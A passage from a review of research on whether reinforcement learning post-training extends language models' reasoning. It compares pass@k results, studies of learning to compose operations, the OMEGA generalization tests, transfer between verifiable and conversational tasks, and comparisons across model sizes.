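In one training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's working for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25.

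They also argue that the trained models' solutions are already among the texts the base model would write, because the base model gives them low perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a response are on average, and it is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and because small differences in perplexity become large differences in probability over a long text. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.20 is about 15 million times as probable as one with a perplexity of 1.22.

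Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model, regardless of how many attempts both were allowed. Distillation can therefore teach a model solutions that its own trial and error would not have produced.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They found that a model which already knew separate operations could learn through reinforcement learning to compose them, applying one to the result of another. The skill carried over to a second task, where the model had learned the separate operations but had never practised combining them with reinforcement learning. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data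 had neither effect.

The transfer to a second task is good evidence that the model learned a general rule, since this training did not cover any of that task's combinations. Yuan and colleagues reply that, on Yue and colleagues' main measure, extra attempts may close the gap between trained and untrained models on easy problems, but that the gap widens on hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues think the two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tasks, which pre-training covers heavily, while Yuan and colleagues used artificial tasks that it hardly covers. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only on tasks near the limit of what it could already do.

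This leaves open when a model can learn composition. *Select and Improve* (2026) used arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. For example, with the prime 7 and the rule f(x) = 3x + 1, f(2) is 0 because 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, which leaves no remainder. Some problems ask for f(2), and others ask which x gives 0. The researchers chained such problems so that each answer fed into the next, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five parts. Accuracy rose substantially if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without them, accuracy did not rise, even though the model could do every part separately.

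*Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that their model sometimes combined operations correctly before reinforcement learning, so the training had some successes to reward. Qu's small models needed a few worked examples of combinations for the same reason. Consistent with this explanation, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills was not always enough for combining them.

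### Harder, combined and rethought problems

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways a mathematics problem can go beyond a model's training. Exploratory problems require applying a method learned in training to a harder case, compositional problems require combining two learned skills, and transformative problems require a different approach.

| Test | Practice problems | Test problem |
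|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles inside an octagon | Count them inside a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find common factors of whole numbers; find roots of polynomials | Find the greatest common factor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that a few given letters can form | Count the n-letter words from three letters, each available n − 1 times |

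In the compositional example, the polynomials are x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. In the transformative example, listing cases becomes impractical as n grows. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting. Accuracy improved most on exploratory problems. On logic-grid puzzles, it rose from 30% to 91% at the difficulty used in training and reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose 31 points at the difficulties used in training but only 8 points at harder ones.

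Training the model to find greatest common factors on a wider range of difficulty levels does not seem to have taught it a general method. Its accuracy at level 5 was 3% without training, and stayed at 3% whether the researchers trained it on levels 1 and 2 or on levels 1 to 4. Euclid's algorithm works for whole numbers of any size, so a model that had learned to carry it out reliably should have improved at level 5, although longer arithmetic also leaves more room for errors.

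Training helped much less on compositional problems, which combine two practised skills. It raised accuracy on rotating polygons from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on compositional problems usually rose by less than 6 points. On transformative problems, accuracy often stayed at zero. In one case, training raised accuracy by 56 points on ordinary questions about the rank of a matrix but lowered it from 70% to 40% on questions that needed another approach, probably because the model kept applying the practised method.

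These were narrow exercises for a small, now old model, and leading models have since solved far harder mathematics. The results are better evidence of what a model can learn from 1,000 similar problems than of what reinforcement learning can achieve with varied problems.

### Transfer between verifiable and open-ended tasks

A program can't check most conversational replies, so developers usually train conversation with a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences to score whole responses. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the type of reward separately. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts. The table shows the average test scores.

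| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics and science | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39 | 51 | 15 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 45 | 72 | 47 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 45 | 69 | 50 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 46 | 69 | 65 |
| Chat | Reward model | 46 | 69 | 70 |

Training on chat improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also made the model much better at conversation, but still far worse than the versions trained on chat. Changing the reward on mathematics prompts made little difference, but changing the prompts from mathematics to chat added 20 points.

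Some of these gains may come from the base model learning to answer at all. Yin and colleagues checked this on one mathematics test and found that badly formatted answers accounted for very little of the improvement. They did not report the same check for code, where scores rose about 20 points even though the mathematics set contained almost no programming prompts.

The trained models also beat the base model on recent AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32. This is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones.

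A language model assigned the conversation scores, and it may favour the same qualities as the reward model. The advantage of chat training remained when the scores were adjusted for length and formatting. But a good reply to an everyday request is much easier to recognise than a good research idea, so success in conversation is limited evidence about the open-ended work on which models have done worst.

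### Model size with the training held fixed

Larger models are usually also newer and trained on different data, so most comparisons can't isolate the effect of size. For instance, the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 and the large models' stability in Ku's LSAT tests could each come from size, training or both.

The few comparisons within one model family are less encouraging than those trends. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a study of Llama 2 chat models by Cao and colleagues. Between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, average performance rose, but the standard deviation across prompts also rose, from 13.3 to 15.6 points. The largest model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst. These models date from 2023 and did not reason at length.

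After training on mixed wordings, variance in Sadrieh's results was 0.114 for the small Llama model and 0.031 for the larger one. This apparently large benefit from size may reflect the models' different training methods. It also depends heavily on the scoring, since the figures were 0.165 and 0.154 when Sadrieh scored the models by the probability of the permitted answers.

For reinforcement learning, the best comparison is Yue and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against versions trained with the same method on the same kinds of mathematics problem. At each size, the base model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew, so the pattern held across a more than fourfold increase in model size. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues leave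 open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the pattern, and even their largest model is about a thirtieth of the size of Kimi K2 Thinking.
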